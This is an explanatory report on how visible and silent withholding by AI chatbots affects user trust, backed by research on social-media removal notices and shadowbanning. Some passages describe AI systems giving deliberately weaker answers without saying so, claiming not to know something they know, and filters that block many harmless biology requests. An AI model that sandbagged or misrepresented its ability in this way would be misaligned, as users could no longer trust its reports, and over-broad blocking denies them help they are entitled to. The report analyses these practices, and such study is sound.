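# How visible withholding of AI outputs affects user trust and reliance

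## What does it mean for an AI system to withhold something visibly?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do not give every user a full answer to every question. The company behind the chatbot may have trained the model to decline or put a filter in front of it, or the model may lack the knowledge. Withholding is visible when the user can see that the system has held something back. It is silent when the system holds something back, or deliberately gives a weaker answer, without telling the user.

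### One question, several kinds of withholding

A pharmacology student might ask a chatbot how snake venom lowers blood pressure and how chemists got a medicine out of it. This is textbook material, since the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of venom, but it is also a question about toxins. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives captopril as an example of how hard it can be to tell beneficial research from harmful research.

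The student may get a bare refusal, such as "I can't answer that," which is the example *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives of this style. A refusal with a reason also explains why the system won't answer. The paper lists redirection separately. In a redirection, the system declines and suggests a safer related topic, perhaps how the body regulates blood pressure in general.

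Partial compliance means giving general information while leaving out the details that the company considers harmful. The student would learn that some venoms contain substances that make blood pressure crash, but not how a laboratory isolates them. Whether the student notices the gap depends on the wording. The version that Zheng and colleagues studied contains no refusal statement, which they say creates an illusion of compliance. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains its models to withhold more openly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows GPT-5 replying to a technical question about setting off fireworks. The reply first names the details it leaves out, then points to safety standards and manufacturers' data. In training, each response is scored from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and its reward is the two scores multiplied together.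 An unsafe answer therefore earns nothing however useful it is, while a clear refusal with good alternatives can still earn a fair amount. Both approaches aim to give general information without the dangerous specifics, but only the GPT-5 reply tells the user what is missing, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

A fallback passes a flagged request to a different model, usually a weaker or stricter one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes this arrangement for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Classifiers, smaller automated systems that screen for risky content, check every request. If one flagged the venom question as toxicology research, the request would go from Opus 5.5 to the less capable Opus 5. The student would see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The classifiers also check files, search results and the chatbot's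 memory, so the student could trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the student changes it back.

Many models also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before the answer. A company may show all of it, a summary or nothing. According to Anthropic's technical documentation page *Thinking*, developers who build on Claude never receive the raw trace. If the company withholds the trace, the student may have a complete answer and lack only a way to check how the model reached it.

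Finally, the student might get a fluent reply that is worse than the model could have produced, with no sign of this. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had weakened the model's answers in this way for some requests about AI development, and backed down when critics objected.

### A rule or a lack of knowledge

These cases differ in whether the user can see that something is missing, and in whether it is missing because of a rule or a lack of knowledge.

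| Form | Can the user see it? | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Yes | Unstated, so either is possible |
| Refusal with a reason | Yes | Whichever the reason names, if the reason is true |
| Partial compliance | Only if the reply mentions the gap | A rule |
| Announced fallback | Yes | A rule |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning trace | Sometimes; a summary can pass for the whole trace | A rule |
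| Silently weakened answer | No | A rule |
| "I don't know" | Yes | Lack of knowledge |

An AI system makes a policy refusal when it declines because a rule forbids the request, whether or not it could have answered. It abstains when it declines because it lacks the knowledge or confidence to answer. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in training data and in the behaviour of finished models, makes nearly the same distinction in its title. Its "cannot" group includes questions about events too recent for the training data. But *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, including refusals over potential harm. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about trust because it separates evidence about what the system can do ("I don't know") from evidence about the company's rules ("I'm not allowed to").

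Users often have little to go on in telling whether a system is withholding an answer or is unable to give one. "I can't answer that" sounds like inability even when a rule is at work. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 70% appealed to ethics, treating the request itself as wrong, 23% gave no reason, 6% mentioned a rule or policy, and 1% mentioned a lack of ability. Because the team chose harmful requests, the 1% figure is a poor guide to how often models cite inability in everyday use. Most of the refusals presumably result from safety training, yet few mentioned that a company had set a limit. The reasons also varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 giving ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals and the older GPT-4o giving no reason in 92% of its own.

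The stated reason may also be false. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, contains an exception to its ban on lying. If a straight answer would reveal dangerous or confidential information, the model should reply as though it did not know. In one example, a user hoping to confirm a recipe for a weapon describes a mixture of chemicals and asks whether it has any known application. The approved reply is that the model is not aware of any. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission and expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use.

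*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, is stricter. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should be open about the fact that it is not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Under OpenAI's exception, a user can be unaware of both the refusal and the reason for it. Anthropic's document also rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best the model can do.

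A model's lack of knowledge can also stay hidden when the model presents a guess as fact. Most people would call that an error rather than withholding, although the user isn't told that the answer is a guess.

Companies have reasons for both kinds of withholding. Abstention avoids the harm that wrong answers do, and OpenAI ranks no answer above a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer last. The rules mostly concern misuse. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that caught almost all biology questions, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. It knew the filter would produce many false positives, or harmless requests blocked by mistake. By August 2026 it had refined the filter, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, but it still keeps a safety margin in which the filter blocks requests that are very likely benign. Whether a block is a mistake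 or part of that margin makes little difference to the person asking.

Developers also hide reasoning to prevent copying. A rival model can be trained on another model's outputs, a practice known as distillation, and reasoning traces are especially valuable for it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent this, and argues that copies can inherit a model's abilities without its safeguards. The company also has an obvious commercial interest in preventing copying.

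### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system is competent and acts in good faith, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) treats reliance as a behaviour that trust influences. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypotheses that people with high trust accept too many wrong recommendations and people with low trust reject too many right ones. But *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the relationship is not linear. A nurse in a hurry may follow a system that she doubts, and an engineer who trusts a system may still check every figure. A survey that finds lower trust after a refusal therefore doesn't show that people rely on the system less, and a drop in reliance doesn't show that they trust it less.

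Researchers describe two kinds of faulty reliance. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. One can measure them by the share of wrong answers a user accepts and the share of right answers the user rejects. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that researchers study underreliance less, although it can do as much harm.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A user accepts 63 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones.

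| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| AI is wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Underreliance is 7 out of 70, or 10%, and overreliance is 24 out of 30, or 80%. A user who accepts 87 answers out of 100 very probably trusts the system a great deal, though one would have to ask to be sure. The user is also badly calibrated. Calibration is the match between how much users rely on outputs and how often those outputs are right, and this user relies on 87% of the answers when only 70% are right.

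A user's acceptance rate can match a system's accuracy even when the user judges individual answers poorly. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time and another user accepts 70 of its 100 answers at random. On average, that user accepts 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones. This means accepting 70% of the wrong answers (overreliance) and rejecting 30% of the right ones (underreliance). For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) favours defining appropriate reliance by whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that standard, accepting everything a very accurate system produces is not appropriate reliance, even if the results are good.

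How much a user should rely on the remaining answers depends on why the system withholds the others. Using the same numbers, suppose the system abstains on 20 of the 30 questions it would have got wrong. It then gives 80 answers, 70 of them right, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 70% to 87.5%. A user with unchanged habits accepts 8 wrong answers instead of 24, although the overreliance rate is still 80%. Now suppose a policy blocks 20 questions for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. On average, it removes 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, leaving 56 right and 24 wrong, so accuracy stays at 70%. Frequent abstentions of the first kind give a user good grounds for relying more on the remaining answers, but policy refusals do not. A user who takes policy refusals as a sign of general carefulness will rely too much on the remaining answers, while one who takes them as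 a sign of incompetence will reject good answers.

### Two ideas from psychology

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to have taken away. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review article, traces it to a basic desire for autonomy, and *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* describes its signs as anger and negative thoughts about whoever threatens the freedom. For a chatbot user, the freedom would be asking a question and getting an answer, and the user could try to restore it by arguing with the chatbot, trying again or going to a competitor.

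Procedural fairness is how fair people find the procedure behind a decision, whatever they think of the decision itself. People accept an unwelcome decision more readily when the procedure seems fair, and *For Me or Against Me?* applies this idea to decisions by AI systems. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* explains that the effect can weaken or even reverse, because an unfair procedure gives people something other than themselves to blame.

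A refusal notice tells users that an option is no longer available, which may provoke them, but it is also the company's best chance to show that it had a reason for the decision.

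## How do social media users respond to removal notices and explanations?

Social media companies were removing posts long before chatbots began refusing questions, so researchers know much more about how people react to removals than to refusals. A removal explanation is a message telling a user why a post was removed. Much of the research uses Reddit, which has thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and moderators, who are mostly volunteers. Moderators often post removal explanations as public comments, so researchers can see who received one and what that person did next.

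### What users do after a removal

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They sorted the removal explanations with topic modelling, a method that groups texts by the words they share, and found that many of them taught users community norms. In their regression models, users who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, the automated accounts that enforce many subreddit rules.

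According to *The Benefits of Explainable Content Moderation*, a blog post that summarises the paper, explanations could also sometimes deter users from posting again, while users who lost a post without any message stayed active as long as they didn't notice. Moderators might therefore make different choices depending on whether they want a busy community or an orderly one.

According to the UF Warrington College of Business, a later study by its professor Liangfei Qiu and a coauthor found similar results on rule-breaking among about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts earned more upvotes, and both effects were stronger when the users had received explanations.

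Neither study assigned explanations at random, however. Moderators may be more likely to explain removals to users who seem to have made an honest mistake, and those users would probably have improved anyway. Estimates of the effect of removal itself have a similar problem, since people who have just broken a rule differ from people who haven't.

In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) studied ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. They usually replied to the comment with the reason for removal and instructions for an appeal, and they temporarily banned users after a third removal within six months.

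The standard approach is to compare a user's behaviour before and after a removal. The team did this for 2,752 removals, using the ten comments on either side. Users broke fewer rules afterwards, swore less, commented more often and changed more people's minds. But a person may break a rule at the height of an argument and then calm down without a moderator's help. Rule-breaking had been rising in the comments before the removal, as one would expect if moderators were catching people at their worst.

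To separate the removal from the cooling-off, the team took advantage of the moderators' delays. About 40% of removals came more than two hours after the comment, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. During that window they had broken a rule but nothing had happened to them yet. The team looked at each user's last comment before the removal and first comment after it, and checked whether moderators eventually took those down as well. They then matched each user with someone whose own rule-breaking comment stayed up slightly longer, and looked at that person's comments around the same point in time. The effect of the removal is the difference between the two changes:

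effect = (after − before, for the user who lost a comment) − (after − before, for the user still waiting)

The team had 775 matched cases for comments in other discussions and 1,139 for comments in the discussion where the user had broken the rule. In both settings, rule-breaking fell significantly more among users who had just had a comment removed. The other improvements were not clearly greater among these users, so cooling off or some other effect of time may explain them.

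This is good evidence that a removal works as a warning, at least for the next comment, but the method measures nothing later. The evidence covers only people who kept commenting from the same account, and users left ChangeMyView somewhat more often after a removal than other commenters did. It also can't separate the effect of the removal from that of the explanation that usually came with it, or of the threat of a ban. ChangeMyView is unusually well moderated, and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that its users may accept removals because the moderators apply the rules consistently. They also cite research on a harsher penalty, temporary blocks at Wikipedia, which found that users broke rules more often afterwards but did not establish that the blocks were the cause.

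Public explanations don't seem to discourage other users who see them from participating, whether or not they deter the person who receives them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) examined 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users over 13 months in two large subreddits, r/askreddit and r/science. Users who had seen someone else receive an explanation went on to post and interact more than similar users who had not.

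### What people think of the notice

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason for it, and 29% expressed some frustration. Users who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to expect to post again. But people who read guidelines may already be more sympathetic to moderators, and an experiment could rule out that explanation.

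Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, ran an experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant saw a post containing either profanity or hate speech, then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a man (John, in the American version) or an algorithm called ModerHate. Every notice said that the post had broken the platform's rules. One version gave no further detail, another added a link to the community guidelines, and another named the specific offence. Participants then rated the decision and the moderator on seven-point scales.

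Naming the offence made the process seem more transparent to participants, whose average transparency rating rose from 4.90 to 5.26 for the algorithm and from 4.66 to 5.33 for the human moderator. Naming the offence did not make the removal seem significantly fairer, and it increased trust at most slightly, and only in the human moderator.

Compared with giving no explanation, the link to the guidelines lowered trust by 0.26 points and the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.28. These estimates are for an algorithm removing profanity, although the paper's abstract presents the finding as general. For a human moderator, the estimates are 0.19 higher for trust and 0.29 higher for fairness, which leaves a very small effect on trust and almost none on fairness. The link therefore seems to reduce trust and perceived fairness mainly when an algorithm removes the content.

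Gonçalves and colleagues did not test why. One plausible reason is that users who follow a link expecting an explanation still have to work out which of many rules applies. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) similarly complained that TikTok's notices cite a violation of the guidelines without saying which one, and that the appeal is just as opaque: "You click a button to appeal, and what happens after that, you don't know." Such notices also leave room for suspicion about the company's motives, and this suspicion is even stronger when users think a platform is acting without telling them.

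Gonçalves and colleagues found that participants rated an algorithm as more transparent than a human moderator when the notice gave no reason, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The difference disappeared when the notice stated the offence. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the two moderators. This fits the Reddit finding that explanations from bots work about as well as explanations from people.

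The content of the post mattered far more than the notice. Participants rated removing hate speech as a fairer outcome than removing profanity, by 1.24 points in the United States, 1.13 in the Netherlands and 0.80 in Portugal. People who agreed with the post thought its removal was less fair. A company's choice of rules can therefore affect how fair users think a removal is more than the wording of its notices can.

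These participants were bystanders, though, and they could see that the post was offensive. Someone whose own post was removed may react differently, especially if the removal was a mistake. In that case, a specific reason might do more harm than a vague one, because the user can see what the moderator got wrong.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal against automated moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy people found the decision, or how much control they felt they had, even though the chance to have a mistake corrected is part of procedural fairness. In their written appeals, participants argued against the decision, but many also objected to automated moderation, inconsistent enforcement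 or the very idea of policing content. An appeal against one decision gives people no say over those things. The experiment measured impressions, so appeals may still be worth having because they correct errors.

### Bots, moderators and the wording of the message

In *Who, Why, and How*, the largest study of removal explanations, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million moderation events from January 2021 to December 2025, covering 9.3 million users in about 61,000 subreddits. They sorted moderators by username into bots, personal accounts and "modteam" accounts, which several moderators share. They then asked whether users withdrew, kept breaking rules, or carried on posting without further trouble.

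Zhou and colleagues call withdrawal self-censorship, and measure it by comparing the number of posts before and after the removal, in windows of equal length:

x = log(posts after ÷ (posts before + 1))

The extra 1 counts the removed post. A formula then turns x into a score between 0 and 1:

self-censorship = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846)))

The score reaches 0.5 when x is −1.846, which means a user posts about 16% as much as before. That is a steeper drop than 95% of Reddit users show from month to month.

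Resistance depends on how often moderators act against the user again. It is the number of further moderation actions divided by the sum of those actions and the user's later posts. The score stays close to zero until this share approaches one half, so it picks out persistent rule-breakers and ignores occasional ones. Compliance has no measure of its own. It is whatever remains after the other two:

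compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

For a user with no further removals, the formulas give these scores:

| Posting after the removal, compared with before | Self-censorship | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Half as much | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 16% as much | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A tenth as much | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Users responded best to removal messages from bots. Average compliance was 0.078 higher after a bot's message than after one from a modteam account, and 0.045 higher than after one from a personal account. Self-censorship was lowest after bot messages and highest after modteam messages, a difference of 0.085. As a rough guide, this is nearly the difference between posting as usual and posting half as much, although the same average would result if a few more users almost completely stopped posting. Resistance barely differed because most users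 in every group had no further removals.

Zhou and colleagues think people take a bot's message less personally, and so feel less reactance, because a bot applies a rule to everyone and doesn't seem to be judging anyone. They suggest that users see no point in arguing with a modteam account, which is neither clearly a person nor clearly a machine. Both ideas are reasonable, but the team had no data on what users thought.

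Bots also tend to handle violations that are easier to fix. In the paper's data, about four-fifths of the bot messages with a classified reason concerned formatting or account requirements, such as a minimum account age, compared with about a third for human-run accounts. Users can meet these requirements by fixing a title or waiting a few weeks, without changing their attitudes. This can't fully explain the bots' advantage, which held within every category of violation and was largest for harmful or illegal content. But the categories are broad. "Harmful or illegal content" includes both copyright infringement and sexual content involving minors, and bots may handle different cases from those that reach a person. The communities differ too, as bots left explanations in almost 52,000 subreddits and modteam accounts in fewer than 1,600.

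Compliance varied with the type of violation, averaging 0.88 after formatting violations and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content. Users who posted harmful or illegal content were more likely both to withdraw and to offend again.

The team also analysed the wording of the explanations. They used software to count words of different types, combined the counts into broader features such as warmth or length, and related each feature to what users did next. Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, with a slope of 0.19 for account issues, 0.80 for low-quality posts and 0.90 for harmful or illegal content. The paper's appendix describes these as logistic regressions, which would mean that each one-point rise in the elaboration score multiplies the odds of resistance by about 1.2 for account issues and about 2.5 for harmful content. Messages that cited numbers and referred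 to the community showed an even steeper slope for harmful content, at 1.14.

Zhou and colleagues call this an "irony of effort". They think a long justification makes users see the matter as serious and become defensive. Alternatively, moderators may write more when the offence is worse or the user is more difficult, in which case the trouble would have come whatever the length of the message. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

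Messages with more cause-and-effect language were associated with less resistance overall, as were warm and positive ones, so the results don't suggest that reasons are harmful in themselves. Messages that linked their points with conjunctions were associated with less resistance after formatting violations but more after account issues. The team interprets this to mean that reasoning helps when the user has a clear rule to follow and an obvious way to fix the problem. A new user, for example, still can't post after learning why the community requires older accounts. These contrasts are suggestive at best, because only 33 of the 480 interactions the team tested between wording and context remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

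Even with 11.8 million events, the study can't show that a bot or a short message causes better behaviour, because moderators were not assigned to cases at random. It also can't show whether explaining is better than saying nothing, because every case in the data came with an explanation. A user who moves to a second account appears to have stopped posting, and a user who learns to evade the filter appears compliant, as does one who would not have broken the rule again anyway. The large sample doesn't fix these problems, and it makes almost any difference statistically significant, so the size of a difference is more informative than its p-value.

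### A legal duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to hosting services generally since February 2024, requires companies to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for restrictions. The duty applies when a company restricts content or an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. It covers removals, demotion in rankings, loss of payments and account suspensions. Exceptions include deceptive commercial content posted in high volume.

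The statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it and the law or contract term the company relied on, and explain why the content falls under that law or term. It must also say whether the company used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. A link to the community guidelines alone would not be enough.

The experiments give mixed support for these requirements. Gonçalves and colleagues' results suggest that giving a specific reason will make decisions seem more transparent, and that admitting to the use of an algorithm does not necessarily make them seem less fair. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that telling users they can appeal may do little to improve their opinion of the decision. A complete statement is also likely to be long, which could backfire with the users who have done the most harm if Zhou and colleagues are right about elaborate messages.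 A company could reduce that risk by putting the specific reason in the first line and the legal detail below it.

None of these studies tested the statements themselves. The Reddit data from Zhou and colleagues overlap with the Act's first two years, but the analysis does not compare European users with others, or the periods before and after the duty began. The Act also requires online platforms to send their statements to a public database, which makes it easier to study what companies remove and why. However, the database contains the companies' accounts of their decisions, not users' reactions. Apart from any effect on trust, users have a reason to value the statements, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

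### Which notices help, and whom

The findings are easier to reconcile once attitudes and behaviour are kept apart.

| Feature of the notice | Attitudes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reason | Seems more transparent; little or no gain in fairness or trust in the experiment | Fewer later removals on Reddit (correlation) |
| Link to the guidelines | Less trust and a less fair outcome, mainly when an algorithm decides | Not measured |
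| Offer of an appeal | No improvement over having no appeal | Not measured |
| Long, elaborate message | Not measured | More repeat offending, especially after serious violations (correlation) |
| Bot as the sender | As fair as a human; seems more transparent if the notice gives no reason | Less withdrawal and higher compliance (correlation) |

The best-supported advice is to tell people which rule they broke. The evidence for this is stronger on behaviour than on attitudes. People can use a specific reason to avoid another removal even if they think the rule is silly. The survey of Reddit users found that those who received explanations thought their removals fairer, while the experiment found no such effect. The survey asked people about their own posts, so the difference may be real, but the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect.

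Explanations seem to help most when the user made an honest mistake and can correct it. The clearest case is a badly formatted title. Explanations help least with people who post harmful material, who may already know the rule. No study here shows that they help people who broke no rule. Users who leave after a removal are the hardest to learn about, and most of the behavioural evidence comes from those who stayed. A notice that drives away the angriest users can therefore appear to have improved everyone's behaviour.

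## How do social media users react when they suspect hidden moderation?

Platforms can also reduce the reach of a user's posts without telling the user, which is called shadowbanning. Reddit uses an extreme version, in which the user can keep posting but nobody else sees the posts. Other platforms often use a milder form called demotion, which ranks "borderline" posts lower so that fewer people see them. A user who gets fewer replies than usual has to guess whether the platform limited their posts or people just weren't interested.

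Researchers call users' ideas about how moderation works folk theories. These lay explanations are usually too simple but still good enough to act on. For *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) asked 519 people who had experienced moderation how they thought the system worked, how it had changed their relationship with the platform and what they had done to seek redress. She concluded that moderation's effects on users go far beyond freedom of expression, and that it should educate people instead of punishing them. Because all of her respondents had experienced moderation, the survey can't show how often people suspect it when nothing has happened.

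### What sets off the suspicion

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative American survey from 2022 on how users diagnosed their own shadowbans. The most common method was noticing a drop in engagement, such as likes or views (44%), followed by checking from a second account whether their posts were visible (42%). Checking from a second account is a reasonable test for posts that a platform has hidden completely, but engagement can drop for many reasons.

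Reddit users have a rare way to check these guesses. When they post in the r/ShadowBan community, a bot replies with whether Reddit has shadowbanned their account. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 such posts by 52,539 users in the decade after the community opened in 2011. Only 3.4% of the posts came from users who had actually been shadowbanned.

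That figure probably makes users look more mistaken than they were. Some may have posted out of curiosity. Reddit also removes individual posts silently, so a user could be wrong about a shadowban but right that a moderator had hidden something. The count leaves out shadowbanned users who never suspected it or didn't know where to ask.

The team also surveyed 500 of the suspicious users in 2021. The most common reason for suspicion was lower engagement than expected, at 16%. Another 10.6% had noticed a removed post and 6.2% a removed comment, while 5.5% thought they had written something controversial or antagonistic. Some users described technical faults that a shadowban can't cause. The answers about removals suggest that visible moderation may lead users to suspect further, hidden moderation.

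Suchow and colleagues model this reasoning as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events a person thinks cause which others, with probabilities attached. An invented example with a single cause and effect shows why false alarms are so common. Suppose a platform has shadowbanned 20 of its 1,000 users. In a given month, engagement drops for 18 of those 20 users (90%) and for 196 of the other 980 (20%). Of the 214 users whose engagement dropped, 18, or about 8%, were shadowbanned.

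Now suppose a user believes that the platform shadowbans 30% of people like her. By the same arithmetic, she should expect 270 shadowbanned users and 140 others to see a drop, so she should put her own chance of being shadowbanned at 66%. Her reasoning is sound, but a user who starts from the 2% figure should think a shadowban unlikely after the same bad month, because the two started with different beliefs about the platform.

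A data centre outage disrupted TikTok in early 2026, just after investors led by Oracle's Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump, took control of its American business. Many of the affected users already distrusted the app's owners, and users accused TikTok of suppressing videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. According to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), large numbers of users downloaded alternatives, and California's governor called for an investigation.

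Eight academics then analysed views of more than 100,000 videos. Views of videos about politics, recipes and the Oscars all dropped to almost nothing around the time of the outage and then began to recover, which makes a campaign against particular topics seem unlikely. The researchers could not rule out a few targeted removals too small to show in the overall trend. They also could not study reports that TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein" in private messages.

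Other suspicions began with real incidents. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* reports that in 2018 Twitter's search bar briefly stopped suggesting the usernames of several prominent Republicans, and that in 2020 TikTok showed videos by Black Lives Matter activists far less often. Some groups have more reason than others to be suspicious. University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes surveys and interviews with users of different races, genders and sexual orientations. Many of those who believed a platform had shadowbanned them felt frustrated and thought badly of the platform. The researchers note that this fits earlier findings of disproportionate moderation, particularly of Black and transgender users.

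### Why view counts are poor evidence

Tests of Twitter accounts suggest that shadowbans exist but that few ordinary users experience them. Ibrahim and Girmay cite repeated tests of about 25,000 American accounts, which found that shadowbans were rare and fell mostly on accounts that behaved like bots. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) used data on millions of Twitter users and found shadowbanned users in connected groups, a pattern it modelled like the spread of a disease. If shadowbans cluster this way, a confirmed case among a user's friends is some evidence about that user's own account, and much stronger evidence than a friend's suspicion.

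Many creators compare the views of similar posts, and some treat a gap as proof of hidden moderation. Advocacy groups and some published studies do much the same on a larger scale, adding up views for each side of a political dispute. Ibrahim and Girmay tested this method on TikTok. In April 2026, they tracked 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour. The videos covered Trump, Israel and Palestine, and American immigration enforcement. For each issue, they checked whether one side got fewer views per thousand followers, their measure of reach. There were too few videos about immigration enforcement to support a conclusion.

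Pooling all the hourly readings overstated the evidence for a gap in reach, because it treated every reading as separate evidence when hourly readings of one video are nearly copies of each other. By that calculation, the probability of a gap that large was below 1 in 10^140 if the two sides really had equal reach. But about 173,000 readings of relevant videos held only as much information as 960 independent ones, and the videos came from only a few dozen accounts. To test how misleading pooling could be, the researchers randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts, which removed any real difference between the sides. The pooled method still reported a significant difference 95% of the time.

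The researchers then gave each account a single value and measured the difference between the sides with a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(an account on side A has more reach than one on side B) − P(it has less)

A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 or −1 means that every account on one side ranks above every account on the other. The gap was 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine, and neither was statistically significant.

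The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, and larger accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. A creator comparing raw view counts can't adjust for these differences.

The team found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos earned more likes, shares and saves per view than those on the other side. They think an unusually engaged audience explains the pattern better than suppression does.

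This result is weaker than a finding of no shadowbanning, because with so few accounts the study could rule out only gaps larger than about 0.5. With a gap of 0.5, an account on the favoured side would have more reach than one on the other side three times out of four, so the study could have missed quite a strong bias. Because it compared the two sides with each other, it would also have missed a policy of demoting all political videos equally. Researchers with access to a platform's own experiments can do better. Ibrahim and Girmay cite one such study, by Huszár and colleagues (2022), which estimated that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries it covered.

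### How many people think platforms censor political views

In the United States, the belief that social media sites censor political viewpoints is now close to universal among Republicans and common among Democrats. In February 2024, Pew Research Center asked 10,133 adults how likely it was that social media sites intentionally censor political viewpoints they find objectionable (Anderson, 2024, *Americans' Views of Technology Companies*). The table gives the share who answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely" in each wave, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

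| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 72% | 85% | 62% |
| 2020 | 73% | 90% | 59% |
| 2022 | 77% | 92% | 66% |
| 2024 | 83% | 93% | 74% |

The parties differ more in how sure they are. In 2024, 66% of Republicans thought such censorship very likely, compared with 25% of Democrats. But most of the recent growth has been among Democrats, whose figure rose 15 points in four years.

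A later Pew publication, *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S.* (St. Aubin and colleagues, 2026), found that substantial shares of adults think social media companies intentionally keep news from reaching the public. Another, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power in Politics* (St. Aubin, 2026), reports that 69% of adults in June 2026 thought social media companies had too much political power, down from 78% in February 2024. That drop doesn't show that fewer people believe these companies censor content, since someone can think a company is biased without thinking it is powerful.

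The censorship question doesn't measure belief in hidden moderation either. A person could answer "very likely" because platforms openly remove hate speech, some of which she considers political opinion. Pew also didn't compare the answers with records of what platforms had removed, so the survey doesn't show how accurate the belief is.

Belief in censorship may not simply follow the amount of moderation. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. According to *Content Moderation Futures*, he soon cut nearly a third of its trust and safety staff and restored more than 6,000 banned accounts. Yet belief in censorship rose between Pew's 2022 and 2024 surveys. Some Democrats may have begun to suspect censorship of their own side, reacting more to who controlled the platform than to how much it removed. This is a guess, because Pew did not ask about reasons and Twitter is only one platform.

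### What censorship does to people's opinions

Reactance theory predicts that people will want to hear a message more if censorship threatens their freedom to hear it. Worchel and Arnold tested this in *The Effects of Censorship and Attractiveness of the Censor on Attitude Change* (1973). They told students that a group had censored a message the students were expecting to hear, and varied how attractive the group was. Censorship made the students want to hear the message more, and it tended to move their opinions towards the message's position even though they hadn't heard the arguments.

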